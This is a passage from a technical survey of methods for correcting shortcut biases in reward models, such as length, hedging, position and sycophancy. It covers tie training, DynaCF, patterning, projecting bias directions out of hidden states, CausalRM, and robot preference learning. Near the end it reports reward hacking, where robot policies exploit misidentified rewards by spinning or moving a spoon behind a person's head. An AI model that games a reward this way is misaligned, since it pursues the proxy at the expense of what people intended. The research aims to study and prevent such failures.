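The test of the reward model itself is less informative. It uses only Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a much shorter answer, and accuracy on these rose from 24.9 to 49.3 percent. Always picking the shorter answer would score 100 percent, and picking at random would score 50. The result therefore shows that the model no longer strongly prefers longer answers, but not whether it can still recognise when a longer answer is better. Its accuracy on RewardBench is at chance level, so that benchmark provides no evidence that it can.

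*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava et al., 2025) introduces Crome, a method that doesn't require anyone to list shortcuts such as length or flattery in advance. A language model names the qualities that a good answer to the prompt should have, then rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one of those qualities. Other added pairs are labeled as ties, as in RRM. The language model has to name the right qualities, though, and change them without changing much else.

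### How preference training learns a shortcut

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) derives mathematically when training gives weight to a spurious feature. It analyses DPO with a log-linear policy, in which an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant for the prompt. DPO then amounts to logistic regression on the differences in features between chosen and rejected answers.

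With one wanted feature and one spurious one, the result fits on a line. For each pair, let $u$ be the chosen answer's value of the wanted feature minus the rejected answer's, and let $v$ be the same difference for the spurious feature. Let $a$ and $b$ be the amounts by which training changes the policy's weights on the two features, so that the margin is $\beta(au+bv)$. While margins are small, the logistic function is nearly a straight line, and the lowest loss is where

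$$b=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[u^2]\,\mathbb{E}[v]-\mathbb{E}[uv]\,\mathbb{E}[u]}{\mathbb{E}[u^2]\,\mathbb{E}[v^2]-\mathbb{E}[uv]^2}.$$

The shortcut can enter in two ways. The first, which Moya and colleagues call mean spurious bias, occurs when chosen answers have more of the feature on average, so $\mathbb{E}[v]$ is not zero. The second is leakage, which occurs when the two features vary together and $\mathbb{E}[uv]$ is not zero. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) points out that cancelling the first does not remove the second. By the formula, if length balancing sets $\mathbb{E}[v]$ to zero but longer answers still tend to be better, $b$ becomes negative and the model penalizes length.

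Moya and colleagues prove that either channel "generically" makes $b$ non-zero, but the two channels can cancel. In the earlier example with 1,000 pairs, where annotators cared only about accuracy, chosen answers were longer on average ($\mathbb{E}[v]=0.48$) and length went along with accuracy ($\mathbb{E}[uv]=0.6$). Because $\mathbb{E}[u]$ was 0.8 and $\mathbb{E}[u^2]$ was 1, the numerator is $0.48-0.6\times0.8=0$, and the model gives length no weight.

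In the two-feature case, a fully trained model relies on the shortcut only if it helps predict the annotators' choices once the wanted feature is known. This happens when annotators like length for its own sake, or when length tracks a quality that the wanted feature doesn't capture. A model whose training stops early is more likely to rely on the shortcut, because the first training step moves $b$ in proportion to $\mathbb{E}[v]$ alone.

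Moya and colleagues also split the loss in performance on new data into two parts. The first comes from estimating the weights from a finite sample and shrinks as the sample grows. The second comes from a change in how the spurious feature relates to quality. Collecting more pairs from the same source does not remove it, because the formula for $b$ contains only averages over that source.

### Why ties counter it

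Moya and colleagues' remedy is to add ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ in the spurious feature, and randomly label one answer in each pair as chosen. The expected loss on a tie is lowest when the model scores both answers equally, so each tie pushes $b$ towards zero. Ties have no direct effect on $a$ because the wanted feature is the same in both answers.

If a fraction $\alpha$ of the training pairs are ordinary and the rest are ties, the two-feature formula gives

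$$\frac{b_{\text{with ties}}}{b}=\frac{\alpha s}{\alpha s+(1-\alpha)t},\qquad s=\mathbb{E}[v^2]-\frac{\mathbb{E}[uv]^2}{\mathbb{E}[u^2]},$$

where $t$ is the average of $v^2$ over the ties. With 70 percent ties and $s=t$, the shortcut keeps 30 percent of its weight. Ties that differ more in the spurious feature have a larger $t$ and reduce the weight further.

Moya and colleagues prove a similar bound for many features under stronger assumptions. They assume that margins are small and that people's preferences don't change when a spurious feature changes but the wanted ones stay fixed. They also assume that the two answers in a tie match on every wanted feature, although they argue that near-ties have a similar effect. A further assumption excludes sets of ties that would strengthen the pull towards the shortcut.

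Whether the correction is right depends on the first assumption. Suppose annotators prefer longer answers because they contain more information, and the developers create ties by padding one answer. In the two-feature model, length has a single weight, so the ties also remove credit that informative answers deserve. A neural network may learn to tell padding from information, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

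Moya and colleagues tested the method on a language model that had to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined a hotel's value. Other details, such as the building's age and the lobby's size, were only correlated with value in the training data. The table gives accuracy on three kinds of test pairs.

| Training | Same correlation as in training | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
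|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| With 70 percent ties | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |

Accuracy rose by 22.5 points under the reversed correlation and didn't fall under the original one. But the researchers invented the task and knew which features were irrelevant, so they could make ties that were very nearly correct. They list evaluation on natural preference data as a next step.

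For ordinary text, someone has to decide that two answers are equally good. A commenter on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper, raised the case where developers can measure only how good an answer looks after careful inspection. According to the reply, ties can't take the model beyond that measure, but they still reduce its reliance on whatever looks good at a glance.

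### Which ties are worth adding

A tie changes nothing if the model already scores the two answers equally. In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show that a tie's effect on the log-linear policy is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the margin between the two answers' scores. They train a model on ordinary pairs, measure its margin on every candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction. They then train a new model on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

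On a version of the hotel task with the correlation reversed, 500 ties selected this way gave 92.1 percent accuracy, compared with 74.6 percent for 500 random ones. In a second task, the safe answer to a prompt usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Selected ties gave 68.4 percent accuracy on this task, compared with 59.3 percent for random ones.

In both tasks, the researchers controlled the spurious attributes, so they could construct exact ties. When ties are imperfect, a large margin may mean that one answer really is better and the model has correctly scored it higher. Selecting by margin would then favour the mislabelled ties and train the model to ignore real differences. Moya and colleagues say that their study doesn't address how to construct reliable ties.

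### DynaCF: less weight for fragile pairs

DynaCF, by Liu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind RRM), adds no pairs. As described earlier, it gives a pair less weight if surface edits to the chosen answer change the margin. The weight is

$$w=\max\big(0.1,\;1-\bar\Delta-\mu F\big),$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average size of the change in margin, $F$ is the share of edits after which the rejected answer scores higher, and $\mu$ is the penalty for such reversals. If two edits lower a margin of 1.0 to 0.8 and 0.6, the average change is 0.3 and the pair keeps 70 percent of its weight.

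Applying this to the 1,000 pairs shows why DynaCF recomputes the weights during training. The example assumes that the edits remove the extra length from a longer chosen answer and leave a shorter chosen answer unchanged, and it omits the reversal penalty. The table also includes 1,000 ties between equally accurate answers of different lengths. $a$ is still the weight on accuracy and $b$ the weight on length.

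| Correction | Annotators cared only about accuracy | Annotators mostly followed length when the two conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | $a=2.20$, $b=0$ | $a=0.67$, $b=1.52$ |
| 1,000 ties | $a=2.20$, $b=0$ | $a=1.00$, $b=0.52$ |
| DynaCF weights, computed once from the uncorrected model | $a=2.20$, $b=0$ | $a=0.67$, $b=-0.78$ |
| DynaCF weights, recomputed until they settle | $a=2.20$, $b=0$ | $a=0.67$, $b=0.60$ |

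None of these corrections affects a model that has no preference for length, whereas PRISM's decorrelation penalty gave the same model a negative weight on length. In the last column, weights computed only once overcorrect because they still penalize a preference that has already shrunk. Recomputing them weakens the correction as the preference shrinks.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, weights computed only once failed for a different reason. The team computed them after a short warm-up, when the model had probably not yet learned many shortcuts. Accuracy on RM-Bench was 1.3 points below the plain model's overall and slightly below it on Hard pairs. When the team recomputed the weights more and more often, overall accuracy was 1.6, 2.8 and 3.6 points above the plain model's.

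The weight also depends on the scale of the rewards. If a model doubled all its scores, it would rank every answer as before, but the edits would move its margins twice as much, so DynaCF would give the pairs less weight. DynaCF makes the edits with fixed rules rather than a language model. It edits only chosen answers, so a long, heavily formatted rejected answer goes unchecked. Liu and colleagues tested DynaCF only on reward-model benchmarks, so its effect on a policy is unknown.

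### Patterning, and the 44-point fall

Patterning, the method that Wang and colleagues used to raise accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs by 14.2 points, sets the weights from a benchmark. The researchers first train a reward model normally, then sample many slightly different versions of it that still fit the training data well. For each version they record the loss $\ell_j$ on every training pair $j$ and the loss $\phi_i$ on each part $i$ of RM-Bench. The susceptibility is

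$$\chi_{ij}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_i,\;\ell_j-L\big),$$

where $L$ is the average training loss and the covariance runs over the sampled versions. If versions that do better on pair $j$ tend to do worse on the Hard pairs, the susceptibility is positive, and giving pair $j$ more weight should raise the Hard loss.

The researchers then choose a target. The simpler of their two was to raise the loss on Easy pairs and lower it on Normal and Hard pairs, in the proportions $(2,-1,-2)$. The weight of pair $j$ is

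$$\rho_j=1+k\,(\chi^{+}d)_j,$$

where $d$ is the target, $k$ sets the strength and $\chi^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the susceptibility matrix, which finds the smallest change in weights that should produce the target. About 5 percent of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

One part of RM-Bench has prompts that may look unsafe but that a model should answer. The right response is a full answer, and the wrong one is a refusal, which is usually short. Accuracy on the Easy pairs in this part fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent. The target was to reward elaborate answers less, so the method searched for training pairs that teach a preference for elaborate answers. It found many in which a full answer had beaten a short refusal.

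Wang and colleagues identified 2,112 pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. Their average weight was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and 27 percent had their labels swapped. Training on these pairs leads a reward model to prefer long answers, but also to prefer a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal. Reducing their influence removed both effects.

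To check this explanation, the researchers set the weights of the 2,112 pairs back to 1 and trained again. The loss of accuracy shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points, while the gain on Hard pairs across the benchmark was 14.6 points, slightly more than before. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from reweighting these pairs, which the correction didn't require. The finer target lost only 1.7 points here, though its loss on RewardBench 2 was larger.

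Length alone doesn't explain the weights. Their correlation with the difference in word count was only −0.23, and reweighting based purely on length did far worse on RewardBench 2. Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, but other models can reuse the weights. Weights from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on the 2-billion version and 13.6 on the 27-billion version, but only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B.

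### What each method takes for granted

The methods differ in who has to name the shortcut and in what must be true of the added or edited answers.

| Method | Who names the shortcut | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| RRM | Nobody | Any answer written for the prompt is better than a borrowed one, and the shortcut is visible without the prompt |
| Length augmentation | The developers, for length only | A language model can change length without changing content, and the reverse |
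| Crome | Nobody, but a language model names the wanted qualities | Edits change the named quality and little else |
| Tie training | The developers, in the published language-model tests | The two answers in a tie are equally good |
| DynaCF | The developers, through the editing rules | The edits keep everything that matters |
| Patterning | Whoever built the benchmark | Lower accuracy on its Easy pairs is an acceptable price |

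Most of these methods depend on edited answers, so they face the problem RATE was designed to solve: the editor also makes changes it wasn't asked to make. These changes do more harm in training than in measurement. If a shortened answer has lost a useful step and the developers label the pair a tie, the reward model learns that the step is worthless. A bad edit does less harm in DynaCF because the edited answer never enters the loss and the original pair is only given less weight. Patterning needs no edits of its own, but its target is based on RM-Bench, where a language model wrote the plainer versions of the answers, so any mistakes in those versions affect the target.

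Developers could also use RATE's solution to improve the ties. They would pair two rewritten answers, instead of an original and its rewrite, so that both have been tidied in the same way.

Of these methods, tie training addresses sycophancy most directly. Developers could write two answers that give the same verdict on a poem, one of them flattering, and label the pair a tie even if annotators would have picked the flattering one. The published experiments on language models used hotels and emojis, so it is still unknown whether this works for flattery.

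## Removing a bias inside the reward model

Most of the corrections described so far require retraining the reward model with a different loss or different pairs. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) edit a finished reward model instead. They change its hidden state, the list of numbers that the final layer turns into a reward. The method needs a few hundred examples per bias and no preference labels, so it can in principle also correct a bias that came from the annotators' choices.

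They tested five reward models. Four are recent models that score well on benchmarks, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

### A direction for a bias

A hidden state is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find the direction that corresponds to verbosity, Fein and colleagues collect verbose and concise correct answers to the same questions and record the hidden state at the last token of each. The direction $p$ runs from the average concise answer to the average verbose one, scaled to length one:

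$$p=\frac{\bar h_{+}-\bar h_{-}}{\lVert \bar h_{+}-\bar h_{-}\rVert}.$$

They then remove the part of every hidden state $h$ that lies along $p$:

$$h_{\text{null}}=h-\alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p.$$

The strength $\alpha$ is 1 in all but one of their experiments. When they remove several directions at once, they first make the directions perpendicular to one another.

If the final layer is linear, so that $r=w^{\top}h+b$, the effect on the reward is

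$$r_{\text{null}}=r-\alpha\,(w^{\top}p)(p^{\top}h).$$

The factor $w^{\top}p$ is the reward for one step along $p$, and $p^{\top}h$ is how far along $p$ the answer lies.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the average concise correct answer lies at (2, 1), the average verbose one at (5, 5), and a concise wrong answer at (1, 1). The difference between the two averages is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $p=(0.6,\,0.8)$. If $w=(1,-2)$ and $b=0$, then $w^{\top}p=-1$, so this reward model penalises verbosity.

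| Answer | $p^{\top}h$ | Original reward | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, correct | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Verbose, correct | 7.0 | −5.0 | −1.5 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| Concise, wrong | 1.4 | −1.0 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

The original model scores the wrong answer above the verbose correct one. At $\alpha=1$, the two correct answers tie and both beat the wrong one. At $\alpha=1.5$, the penalty on verbosity becomes a bonus.

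With a linear final layer and $\alpha=1$, the projection always gives the two groups of examples that define $p$ the same average reward. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand that the two groups deserve equal rewards. The projection also removes any wanted quality that lies along $p$. If a right and a wrong answer differed only in that direction, they would get the same score afterwards, even if the original model had scored them differently.

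### When a correct answer loses for being long

For the length test, Fein and colleagues used GSM8K, a dataset of school math problems. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solutions to average 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

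| Reward model | Concise correct solution, before → after projection | Verbose correct solution, before → after projection |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa is biased toward longer solutions. It can't tell a correct solution from a wrong one when the two are about equally long, but it usually picks the correct one if that one is much longer. The four newer models are biased toward shorter solutions. On at least a quarter of the problems, lengthening the correct solution was enough to make the AllenAI model score the wrong one higher.

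Fein and colleagues attribute this to the newer models' training data, which developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. If so, the curation overcorrected. A neutral model would ignore padding, and a model that penalises padding makes as many mistakes as one that rewards it equally strongly. Where longer answers also tend to contain more information, the penalty does more harm. In the earlier calculation with desirability, information and padding, a length weight of −½ would misrank 41 percent of pairs, compared with 25 percent for a completely neutral model.

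Some of the long rewrites may contain new mistakes that justify a lower score, but mistakes are probably not the main cause, because the projection recovered most of the lost accuracy in three of the four newer models without hurting their accuracy on concise solutions. In Skywork-Llama-8B, it recovered little of the lost accuracy. In DeBERTa, it removed the bias but left the model no more accurate than chance.

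The penalty may also be specific to padded mathematics. On the mixed prompts of RewardBench 2, the rewards of all four newer models rise with length (rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47). Removing the GSM8K direction lowered DeBERTa's correlation from 0.61 to 0.07, as intended, but raised the AllenAI model's from 0.37 to 0.44. Pooled correlations can mislead, as they did for ODIN, but these suggest that removing a direction learned from one kind of text can strengthen a preference for length in other text.

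### Hedged answers

People would usually rather have a wrong answer with a warning than a confident wrong answer. Fein and colleagues therefore propose that a competent reward model should rank direct correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers, and direct wrong answers. They tested whether reward models follow this ranking on multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks, hedging some answers by starting them with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

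Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The models also scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong answer about 83 percent of the time, averaged over all models and benchmarks. Removing the hedging direction eliminated the average loss of accuracy, and the models then scored the hedged wrong answer higher about 60 percent of the time.

The projection did more than remove the reward models' penalty for hedging. The table shows how often the models preferred the direct version of a correct answer to the hedged version, again averaged over models and benchmarks.

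| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the reward model gets right | 92% | 65% |
| Questions the reward model gets wrong | 81% | 40% |

The gap between the rows grew from about 11 to 26 points, so the corrected models' preference for hedging depends more on whether they can answer the question. Before the correction, a general bias against hedging seems to have masked this signal. The drawback is that the corrected models now prefer the hedged version in about a third of the cases where they can identify the right answer.

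A related experiment shows why the strength $\alpha$ matters. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and recorded which label earned the highest reward. They correlated this label with whether the model ranked the correct answer first. Here they removed a separate direction for each confidence level.

| Reward model | No correction | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=1.5$ |
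|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Full removal ($\alpha=1$) doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the two Llama-based models, which started out better calibrated. The confidence directions evidently carried useful information in those two models. Removal at half strength harmed neither of them and helped one, but a developer who tried only full removal would have concluded that the correction doesn't suit these models.

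### Position and model style

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its place in a list of options. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option from A to D and measured how much accuracy varied. For DeBERTa, an older model, projecting out the position directions reduced the standard deviation across positions from 22 points to 6, averaged over the four benchmarks. For the four newer models, which developers would use today, the average fell only from 7.0 to 6.3 points. When the options appeared in a sentence instead of a lettered list, the newer models' average gap between first and last place fell only from 7.6 to 6.6 points.

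Model style is harder to define. The idea is that a reward model may favour text that sounds like a particular language model, perhaps because that model wrote much of the training data. For each of ten language models $m$, Fein and colleagues compute how likely the model finds an answer, per byte of text, and subtract the median for the other nine:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y)=s_m(y\mid x)-\operatorname*{median}_{k\neq m}\,s_k(y\mid x),\qquad s_m(y\mid x)=\frac{\log P_m(y\mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}.$$

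A high value means the answer is more typical of model $m$ than of the others. Across 4,800 answers, the rank correlation between this measure and the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value. The correlations were largest for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ranging from 0.18 to 0.37 across the five reward models.

This is weaker evidence of a bias than the length and hedging tests, which held correctness fixed. This test didn't hold quality constant, so the answers to which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assigns unusually high probability may simply be better. It would be odd if five reward models with different training histories had all learned to prefer the same model's style, although they may share some sources of data. The paper reports no attempt to project style out of the rewards.

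### What the projection costs

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1 percent before any correction. Removing either the length directions or the position directions lowered it to 69.3 percent, while removing the hedging directions left it at 70.1. Removing the length, position, hedging and confidence directions together gave 69.3. The largest drop for a newer model was 1.9 points, for AllenAI-Llama-8B without its length direction.

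Fein and colleagues conclude that the corrected models are no worse than the originals within a margin of 5 points. That margin is generous, since about 5 points separate the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard. DeBERTa also adds little to the comparison because its accuracy before the correction was only 26.4 percent, about what guessing among four answers would give.

Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in the scale of the rewards. In one of the Skywork models, removing the hedging direction shrank the average gap between chosen and rejected answers from 20.2 to 5.2 points of reward but changed accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Since smaller rewards act like a larger $\beta$, a developer who swapped in the corrected model without rescaling its rewards would get a policy that learned much less from them. Lamparth and colleagues later tested the effect on selected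 answers using best-of-N, and removing length directions improved the results for four of the five reward models and worsened them for AllenAI's.

### Biases that resist a single direction

Fein and colleagues classify biases by whether a linear correction reduces them. They call the ones it reduces (length, uncertainty and position) "low-complexity" and the others (sycophancy and model style) "high-complexity". This division is practical and doesn't imply that any bias is exactly linear.

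The test for sycophancy added a user's suggestion to the question, such as "I think the answer is B". On questions that a reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion, a wrong suggestion changed its choice in 24 to 63 percent of cases. Removing the direction from disagreement to agreement had a small effect. Averaged over models and benchmarks, the share of right answers that the models abandoned after a wrong suggestion fell only from 44 to 38 percent. On school mathematics, the AllenAI model's share rose from 76 to 89 percent. Meanwhile, the share of wrong answers that a correct suggestion corrected fell from 51 to 27 percent.

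Harmful agreement barely fell while helpful agreement almost halved, which is a stronger sign of failure than the loss of helpful agreement alone. A reward model that ignored suggestions completely would also lose helpful agreement, because no suggestion could correct it, but it would never abandon a right answer because of a suggestion. A likely reason for the failure is that the projection subtracts the same amount for every step towards agreement, whether or not the user is right. By itself, it can't penalise agreement with a mistaken user and spare agreement with a correct one.

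As further evidence for the division, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate two kinds of answer by their hidden states, removed the direction it used, and then trained another classifier. The table gives the range of AUC scores across the five reward models. AUC is 0.5 for a classifier that guesses and 1 for a perfect one.

| Bias | What the classifier separates | First classifier | After removing one direction |
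|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Verbose and concise answers | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Uncertainty | Hedged and direct answers | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | Positions of the correct option | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with wrong and with right users | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Model style | Answers in different model styles | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

The length and uncertainty rows fit the claim well. One direction carries most of the information, except in the smallest Skywork model, where a second classifier could still separate long from short answers.

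The other rows support the division less clearly. The sycophancy classifier was meant to separate justified from unjustified agreement, whereas the counterpart of separating long from short answers would have been separating agreement from disagreement. Its low scores help explain why removing agreement hurts both kinds, but they don't show that agreement itself lacks a direction. The style scores are similar to the position scores before and after the removal, yet the paper puts position among the easy biases and style among the hard ones. The projection also did little about position bias in the newer models.

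Other work also suggests that linear methods can address at least some sycophancy. According to *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) argue that sycophancy in language models consists of several components, each with its own direction. If reward models are similar, removing a single direction for agreement in general would be too blunt.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the weights of the final layer. This is the same projection written differently, since removing $p$ from every hidden state is equivalent to subtracting $\alpha(w^{\top}p)p$ from $w$. The method finds a direction for each of several named attributes and uses held-out preference pairs to limit how much each edit may reduce accuracy. For a new dataset, it then selects the attributes that most affect the scores. Averaged over five reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs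 rose from 52.5 to 60.8 percent. Policies selected or trained with one of the edited models were also less sycophantic, at similar quality, according to a language model judge. That test doesn't measure agreement with a mistaken user, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They switched off the ten features most closely tied to Markdown, which raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs by 7.3 points on average and lowered it on Easy pairs by 5.1. When they instead subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain text from the hidden states, overall accuracy fell to between 48 and 60 percent, which suggests that this difference also contained information about content.

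### CausalRM: two representations instead of one

Projection requires someone to name the bias and write examples of it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid this with CausalRM, which learns during training to sort the contents of the hidden state $h$ into two parts. The part $z_c$ should hold what causes people's preferences, and $z_n$ should hold everything else, such as length. Only $z_c$ feeds the reward. Leaving out the weights on the terms, the training objective is

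$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\mathrm{KL}_c+\mathrm{KL}_n+\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2-\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}.$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss for the reward computed from $z_c$. The two KL terms limit how much information each part can hold, and $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$ is the error in reconstructing $h$ from both parts, which stops the network from simply discarding information. $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss of a second output layer, the adversary, which predicts the annotator's choice from $z_n$. Training adjusts the adversary to improve its predictions and adjusts $z_n$ to make them worse, so $z_n$ should end up with nothing that helps predict the choice.

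Shortcuts are hard to remove this way because they help predict which answer annotators choose. If annotators chose the longer answer 70 percent of the time, the adversarial term pushes length out of $z_n$, and the preference loss pulls it into $z_c$, where it can affect the reward. Only the KL limit on $z_c$ counteracts this, and it also restricts useful information. The objective therefore separates information that predicts the labels from information that doesn't, but it doesn't necessarily separate the causes of preference from shortcuts.

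CausalRM does better in practice than one would expect from this argument. Yang and colleagues planted a shortcut by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 percent of the chosen answers and 20 percent of the rejected ones. If they added it to each answer independently, the chosen answer had the phrase in 94 percent of the pairs where only one answer had it. They then added the phrase at random to 30 percent of the test answers. On pairs from the same source, a standard reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than a standard model trained on clean data, while CausalRM was 1.7 points less accurate than CausalRM trained on clean data.

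It was also more accurate without a planted shortcut, by about 2 points on mathematics and on dialogue. A policy trained with it solved 74.0 percent of problems from two mathematics benchmarks, compared with 67.8 percent for a policy trained with the standard model. These are averages over three runs, and the differences are several times larger than the variation between runs.

The evidence on particular biases is weaker. CausalRM's average reward hardly varied with the length of correct solutions, whereas the standard model gave longer solutions lower rewards. But harder problems need longer solutions, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. Yang and colleagues describe the planted phrase as a test of sycophancy, but an answer can begin with "Sure" and still correct the user. No one has tested whether CausalRM would score a correction of a user's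 false belief above an endorsement of it.

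## Robot preferences with stated reasons

Robots trained on preference pairs can learn shortcuts too. Each pair contains two trajectories, which are recordings of what a robot sensed and did. The shortcut may be the speed of a joint or the colour of a box. One proposed correction is to ask people for a short reason with each preference.

### Accurate rewards, bad behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a person's mouth with a spoon, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which the researchers used to label the preference pairs. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

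| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | Success of the policy trained on the learned reward | Success of the policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one, so the reinforcement learning algorithm wasn't at fault. In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. High joint speeds were weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and spinning produced such high speeds that even a small weight on speed led to a large reward. In Feeding, the robot moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the model had learned to reward a lower signed distance to the mouth, which keeps falling after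 the spoon has passed the mouth.

Joint speed is a distractor feature, an input that doesn't affect the true reward. Removing distractors from Reacher improved the policy almost in proportion to the number removed. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding. There, as with length, the reward model had learned the wrong use of a feature it needs, the distance to the mouth.

The high accuracies are less surprising given that Tien and colleagues generated the training and test trajectories in the same way, by adding random actions to a good policy. They made 52,326 training pairs per task from only 324 trajectories. Few of the training or test trajectories would have shown an arm spinning at full speed. Adding comparisons of the learned policy's own trajectories over 50 rounds of retraining didn't solve the problem. A penalty for behaviour unlike the training data didn't solve it either, and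 the policy learned to exploit the penalty as well.

*CriticHack* (2026) reports a similar failure in reward models that score camera images. As policies improved at their task, they also handled the wrong object more often, in simulation and on a physical robot. The reward models still separated successes from failures, so neither their accuracy nor the policies' success rates revealed the problem. The paper's explanation matches the formula of Shapira and colleagues, in which a failure becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of competing outcomes.

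### Turning a reason into a direction

Preference pairs alone can't show which of two confounded features a person cared about. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) adds a written reason to each pair, such as "because it avoids collisions". Its method, ReCouPLe, uses a frozen pretrained language model, T5, to turn the task description into a vector $\theta$ and the reason into a vector $\psi$. A second network, the trajectory encoder, learns to turn each trajectory $\tau$ into a vector $\phi(\tau)$ in the same space, and the reward is $r(\tau)=\phi(\tau)^\top\theta$.

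ReCouPLe splits the trajectory's vector into a part along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel=\frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_\perp=\phi-\phi_\parallel.$$

The reward splits in the same way, into $r_\parallel=\phi_\parallel^\top\theta$ and $r_\perp=\phi_\perp^\top\theta$. Fein and colleagues used such a projection to remove an unwanted direction from a reward model. ReCouPLe uses it to make the preference depend on a wanted one. With $\tau_w$ for the preferred trajectory and $\tau_l$ for the other, the main loss is

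$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\parallel(\tau_w)-r_\parallel(\tau_l)\big)+\lambda_{\text{eq}}\big(r_\perp(\tau_w)-r_\perp(\tau_l)\big)^2.$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, computed only from $r_\parallel$, the part of the reward along the reason. The second penalises any difference between the two trajectories in the rest of the reward, $r_\perp$. A further term prevents $r_\parallel$ from making up the whole reward, and the model can satisfy this term by adding the same $r_\perp$ to both trajectories.

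A looser version replaces this equality with an inequality. It lets $r_\perp$ differ, but trains the preferred trajectory's advantage in $r_\parallel$ to be larger than its advantage in $r_\perp$. It also includes the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the total reward.

### The box example

Suppose someone wants a robot to pick up a box large enough for toys. In every training pair, one trajectory picks up a large red box and the other a small blue one, and the person prefers the large box. A reward for red fits these pairs just as well as a reward for size, but it fails when the large box is blue.

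Hwang and colleagues' experiments add a second task with the colours reversed. For example, the robot might also have to place the larger box in a bin, and in that task the larger box is always blue. Let $s$ be 1 if the robot handles the large box and −1 if it handles the small one, and let $c$ be 1 for red and −1 for blue. In two dimensions, let $\psi=(1,0)$ represent the reason "the box is larger", $\theta=(1,1)$ the picking task and $\theta=(1,-1)$ the placing task. The table compares three trajectory encoders, and its numbers are the same for both tasks.

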